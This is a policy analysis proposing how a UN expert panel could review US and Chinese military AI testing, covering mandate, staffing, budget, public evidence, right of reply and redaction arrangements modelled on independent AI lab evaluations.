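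### Years and countries

January 2023 is a convenient starting date because researchers have already collected Chinese military procurement notices from that month on. The mandate also needs an end date, perhaps December 2026, because developers change Maven so often that the panel would otherwise always have another version to examine.

The mandate could avoid singling out the United States and China by using a general rule, such as covering the ten countries with the largest military budgets. That would also include Russia, Britain and France, giving all five permanent members of the Security Council a reason to vote against the panel, so the rule is better suited to a General Assembly mandate.

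The mandate should also define "research" to include changes to software already in service. Otherwise a government could decline to discuss Maven by saying it finished developing the system years ago.

### Choosing the experts

The UN's panel on North Korea had eight experts at its largest, which is few enough to write a report together. A panel studying testing could also have eight. Three should have tested machine-learning systems themselves, and two should be retired officers who have used targeting software or uncrewed vessels. The others could be a lawyer who has reviewed new weapons, a statistician, and a procurement analyst who reads Chinese. The panel needs both technical and military experience because a computer scientist may not know that soldiers switch off an algorithm they distrust, and an officer may accept an accuracy figure without asking which pictures the engineers used.

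Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN chose the members of its civilian AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN bodies and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reviewed the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed the members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominees from the United States, but the US government voted against the appointments.

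An open call for candidates would also suit a military panel, but a second vote on the names would be risky, as the Council's unstaffed Iran panel shows. The mandate should therefore say that the Secretary-General "appoints" the members rather than "proposes" them.

One American and one Chinese member would help the panel understand the material it reads, but each could also pass information about the panel's work to their own government. It would be sensible to bar both from drafting the chapter on their own country, and to choose a chair from a country without a large military AI programme.

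Panel members who have held security clearances may know relevant facts that they cannot share. Someone who has tested American targeting software knows what to ask, but has promised to keep secrets for life and may have to show the Pentagon any draft before publication. A retired Chinese engineer would face similar duties under the state secrets law. If such members spoke freely, they would be breaking the law. If they said "I can't tell you why, but that's wrong", their colleagues could not judge the claim. The simplest rule is that a fact counts only if all eight members have seen the evidence for it. The panel would lose some true information, but no member could influence its findings with secret evidence.

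Company ties are just as hard to avoid. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists people from the private sector on the civilian panel. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that evaluators of its models should not hold equity in the company. The review panel could apply the same standard to equity in any company that sells AI to a military.

A ban on anyone who had ever worked with such a company would leave very few candidates. CSET found that the leading winners of the PLA's AI contracts included institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close links to the defence sector. American universities also take Pentagon money. Members could instead publicly declare their past employers and stay out of discussions about them.

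### Staff, months and cost

A study of testing in ten countries might take 14 months: three to recruit the experts, six to collect evidence, two to draft, one for governments to reply, and two to correct and translate the report. The unit costs below are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 people × 11 months × $18,000 | $1,584,000 |
| Support staff | 5 people × 14 months × $15,000 | $1,050,000 |
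| Travel | 8 experts × 6 trips × $5,000 | $240,000 |
| Translation and document collection | Lump sum | $300,000 |
| Secure equipment and outside security tests | Lump sum | $300,000 |
| Reserve | 15% of the above | $521,100 |
| **Total** | | **About $4.0 million** |

UN sanctions panels of five to eight experts have typically cost between $1 million and $3 million a year, so this estimate is on the high side, mainly because of translation and security. Once the experts had started work, each month of delay would add about $250,000. Four more experts would add roughly $1 million.

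The experts would have about 380 weeks of working time in total, or 38 for each country. By comparison, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 weeks of work, and interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. It still considered its main estimate highly uncertain. METR had a single question, a willing host and internal data, whereas the UN panel would have three questions per country and much less help. Thirty-eight weeks is enough to study a country's published rules carefully, but not to investigate a weapon.

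Four million dollars is about a tenth of one percent of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which IISD puts at $3.45 billion after deep cuts. Even so, governments argued fiercely over smaller items that year, and a budget committee can stop a panel even if no country vetoes it. In March 2026 the UN's budget advisers recommended funding two support posts for the Iran panel but none of its experts, according to the transcript of the UN's *Administrative and Budgetary Committee*. They cited the panel's slow progress, which the Council had caused.

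Voluntary contributions would avoid that fight. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. The panel could similarly refuse contributions from the countries it was reviewing. But if the panel reviewed the ten largest military spenders, it could not take money from the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain or France. The money would have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

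### What the panel could learn without access

A patient reader can learn a lot from China's procurement notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. Its researchers found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models to extract the bidders and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They then looked up the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

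Nearly 3,800 organisations bid, and fewer than half won a contract. The 25 most successful won 23% of the contracts. Companies that reported no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners, but eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the military. A panel should give both figures, because it could conclude that private companies dominate Chinese military AI if it counted suppliers, or that the state does if it looked at the largest ones. An older CSET study of 273 suppliers emphasised the private companies.

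Some of the award notices cover purchases of test and evaluation technology. Someone studying how the PLA tests AI could use those notices to identify the buyers and suppliers, then look for papers their engineers have published.

Probasco and colleagues at CSET used an OpenAI model to translate more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for bids, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text where necessary. At ten minutes each, one person would need 1,500 hours, or about 38 weeks, to read them all. That would use up the panel's entire allowance for China, so the panel would need similar help from software. Because a Chinese official might object to an OpenAI model, the panel could also run a Chinese one and have a person read every document on which the two disagreed.

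The requests contain some indirect evidence about testing. Many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver, which leaves little time for trials in different weather or against decoys. But most of the projects had small budgets and were probably prototypes, and the PLA may test the successful ones at length later. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems, so the requests are poor evidence of how China tests its most dangerous weapons.

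Chinese specialists sometimes describe their own military's problems in print. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, many of whom worried that the PLA was behind the United States in developing and fielding AI. These articles are valuable because the specialists were writing for other Chinese readers. But the articles are several years old, and an engineer who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe China as behind.

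On the American side, the panel would begin with the Pentagon's list of research programmes and the longer budget documents that describe each programme's plans. A public database records how much the government has committed under each unclassified contract, with a delay of about three months for defence. These records are useful because the widely reported figure for a contract is often its ceiling, and the military may spend much less. Congressional hearings and government auditors' reports add some criticism from people with access. The Pentagon's operational test office has long sent Congress a yearly report on weapons trials, part of which is public.

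With these sources the panel could describe the rules, the suppliers, the approximate spending and some of the failures, but seldom the error rates.

### When one country publishes more

The evidence would be lopsided, and a careless report would present that imbalance as a finding. The Chinese award notices that included a price came to $535.5 million over two years, while the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract alone is nearly $1.3 billion. Neither figure measures what its country spends on military AI, so comparing them could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the whole PLA spends less on AI than the Pentagon does on one product. The Chinese total leaves out classified work and the more than a quarter of notices in CSET's own collection that gave no price. The American figure is a ceiling for several years.

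Rules are just as easy to misread. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after changes to a system. China is not known to have published an equivalent. The correct finding is "no published rule found", but a reader in a hurry will take it to mean that the PLA doesn't retest its weapons. Conversely, if American auditors publish twenty failures and China publishes none, American weapons will look less reliable, although the difference may only be that American auditors were allowed to record failures.

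Such mistakes could also discourage disclosure. A country that released audits and then read about its failures in a UN report that contained almost nothing about its rival might release fewer next time.

The panel could answer every question with "yes", "no" or "no information". It could begin each chapter by stating how many documents it had used and who had published them. When comparing two countries directly, it could use only the kinds of document that both had released. This would exclude much of the American evidence from the comparison, but the panel could still use it in the chapter on the United States.

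Public evidence can also disappear, as the PLA's requests for bids did. Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual requests because they were sensitive. A think tank can ask readers to contact it with questions, but a UN panel making claims about a great power would need to show its evidence. The panel should save a dated copy of each page on the day it finds the page, and publish a hash of the copy. A Chinese member might not be able to handle withdrawn military documents safely, so the panel should not require it.

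### The right of reply

The governments should all receive the draft passages about themselves on the same day and have 30 days to reply. The panel would correct errors of fact and print the replies in full, up to a set length. If a government did not reply, the panel would say so and publish on time.

Comments from the organization under review can improve a report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic's comments before publication led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its method in reviewing the company's August 2026 risk report, though METR did not change any of its conclusions. Even careful researchers make small mistakes that an interested reader will catch. For example, CSET reports that the number of Chinese award notices rose 16% between May–December 2023 and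 the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, show a 20% rise. In a UN report, a mistake of this size could give a hostile government an excuse to dismiss the rest.

A government could also use the reply period to delay the report. It might send 400 pages of objections on the last day, or ask for more time because its secrecy office had not finished its checks. A fixed publication date is the best defence. Governments could still send corrections afterwards, and the panel's staff could post them beside the report.

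### Redaction without a veto

The AI industry has recently tried several ways of letting outsiders publish findings based on secret information. These methods are relevant to the review because Anthropic and its competitors fear revealing their research to one another, much as the Pentagon and the PLA do.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees would work in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. It gave them company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

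METR had accepted weaker terms for its earlier review of the August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, though it did neither. METR also saw only the risk report itself.

The outside reviewers at METR saw more in their work for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began in August, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it included a table of the important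 evidence it could and could not discuss.

These two cases suggest that the right to redact matters more as access improves, because a report by an outsider who has seen little contains little to redact. If a panel saw real test results, it could have to publish its conclusion without the evidence for it. Readers may trust METR in that situation because it has a reputation to protect, but a Chinese general is unlikely to trust a panel that praises American testing based on documents he can't see.

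If a military did let the panel see secret material, the mandate could borrow four rules from these arrangements:

- The government may remove specific facts that would help an enemy, but not conclusions or criticism.
- It must give a general reason for each removal within 30 days.
- The panel marks where it has removed something, and states whether a conclusion depends on it.
- The panel may withdraw a conclusion that no longer makes sense without the missing evidence, and explain that it has done so.

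### Why a military might refuse

An independent report may lead customers and regulators to trust a company more, whereas a military mainly has to worry about what its enemies will learn from one. Even so, Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

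A marked redaction can itself reveal sensitive information. If the American chapter marked a conclusion about bad weather as dependent on withheld evidence, a Chinese analyst would know to investigate that subject. The Pentagon might then insist on removing the mark as well, and readers would no longer know that evidence had been withheld.

Governments would also find the evaluators harder to accept than Anthropic did. Anthropic is an American company, and it chose METR, an American organisation. The UN panel would include citizens of rival countries whom the Pentagon had not chosen. Neither the United States nor China would give a panel member from the other country anything like employee access to a weapons programme.

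Each country could instead appoint its own reviewers with security clearances to examine secret tests at home and send the panel an unclassified summary. American auditors already produce public versions of classified reports on weapons. China has no auditor with comparable independence from the government, so its summary would be less credible. Two official summaries on the same form would still give each country more information than it has now.

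### Public and confidential versions

A single confidential report for all fifteen members of the Council would be a bad compromise. It would give the United States and China whatever the other had disclosed, while the public would see only an edited version. It would probably leak anyway, as one of the North Korea panel's reports did.

METR used a better arrangement with four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and received a private report about itself. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public facts appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it. METR also says the public report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

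The UN panel could do the same. Each government would get a private annex with questions about its own testing, and everyone would get the same public report. In an annex, the panel might tell the Pentagon, for example, that two of its published rules appeared to contradict each other in a way that an enemy could exploit if the rules were followed literally. The public report would mention the contradiction without the details.

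A drawback of private annexes is that Beijing might suspect the panel had told the Americans something useful about China, or had criticised them more harshly in private than in public. The panel could reduce this suspicion by promising that each annex would discuss only its recipient, and by letting any government publish its own annex.

Holding secrets would also make the panel a target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A UN panel with notes on American and Chinese weapons would attract national intelligence services, which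 have far more time and money. The $300,000 in the estimate would not keep them out for long. For a first review, the cheapest protection is to accept only material that could be published without much harm and return everything else unopened.

### After publication

The civilian AI panel publishes an annual report and can add briefs on particular subjects, according to the United Nations. A single report would be safer for a military panel, but it would be easy to forget.

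The mandate could ask the Secretary-General's staff to send the same questionnaire again a year later and publish the new answers beside the old ones. This would cost little and would not require the experts to reconvene. If China left the question on software updates blank in the first year and answered it in the second, that would be real progress, made without any inspections. If both governments ignored the questionnaire twice, other countries would know that a third round was not worth funding.

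### Early signs of failure

The panel can usually tell within the first weeks if its mandate is too vague. The chair could ask every member to write one sample finding and list the documents that would support it. If eight members write findings on eight different subjects, they have understood the question differently. The chair should then ask for clarification, before the panel has spent $2 million.

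One-sided evidence builds up more slowly, because each new American document is useful in itself. The staff could count sources by country every month. If nine out of ten concern the United States at the halfway point, the panel should stop collecting American material and spend its remaining time on Chinese journals, procurement records and interviews. If the imbalance remains, the panel may have to give up direct comparisons and publish separate accounts of the two countries.

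The panel may first learn of a leak when an ambassador objects to a paragraph it has not yet sent out, or when a journalist asks about a chapter that only three people have read. The panel could then restrict access to drafts, but trying to find the source could turn members against one another. If the text is nearly ready, publishing it early may be the better response.

The hardest failure to notice is the gradual softening of findings so that everyone can sign. "The panel found no evidence that the armed forces retest the software" becomes "retesting practices vary", and then "states may wish to share good practices". Each change seems minor, and the member who asked for it can usually give a polite reason. The staff should keep every draft and show the chair any finding that has lost a number, a country's name or the word "no". Members should also be able to adopt a finding by majority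 vote, with a signed dissent of up to a page. An American or Chinese expert under pressure from home could then disagree publicly with a finding without having to get it removed.
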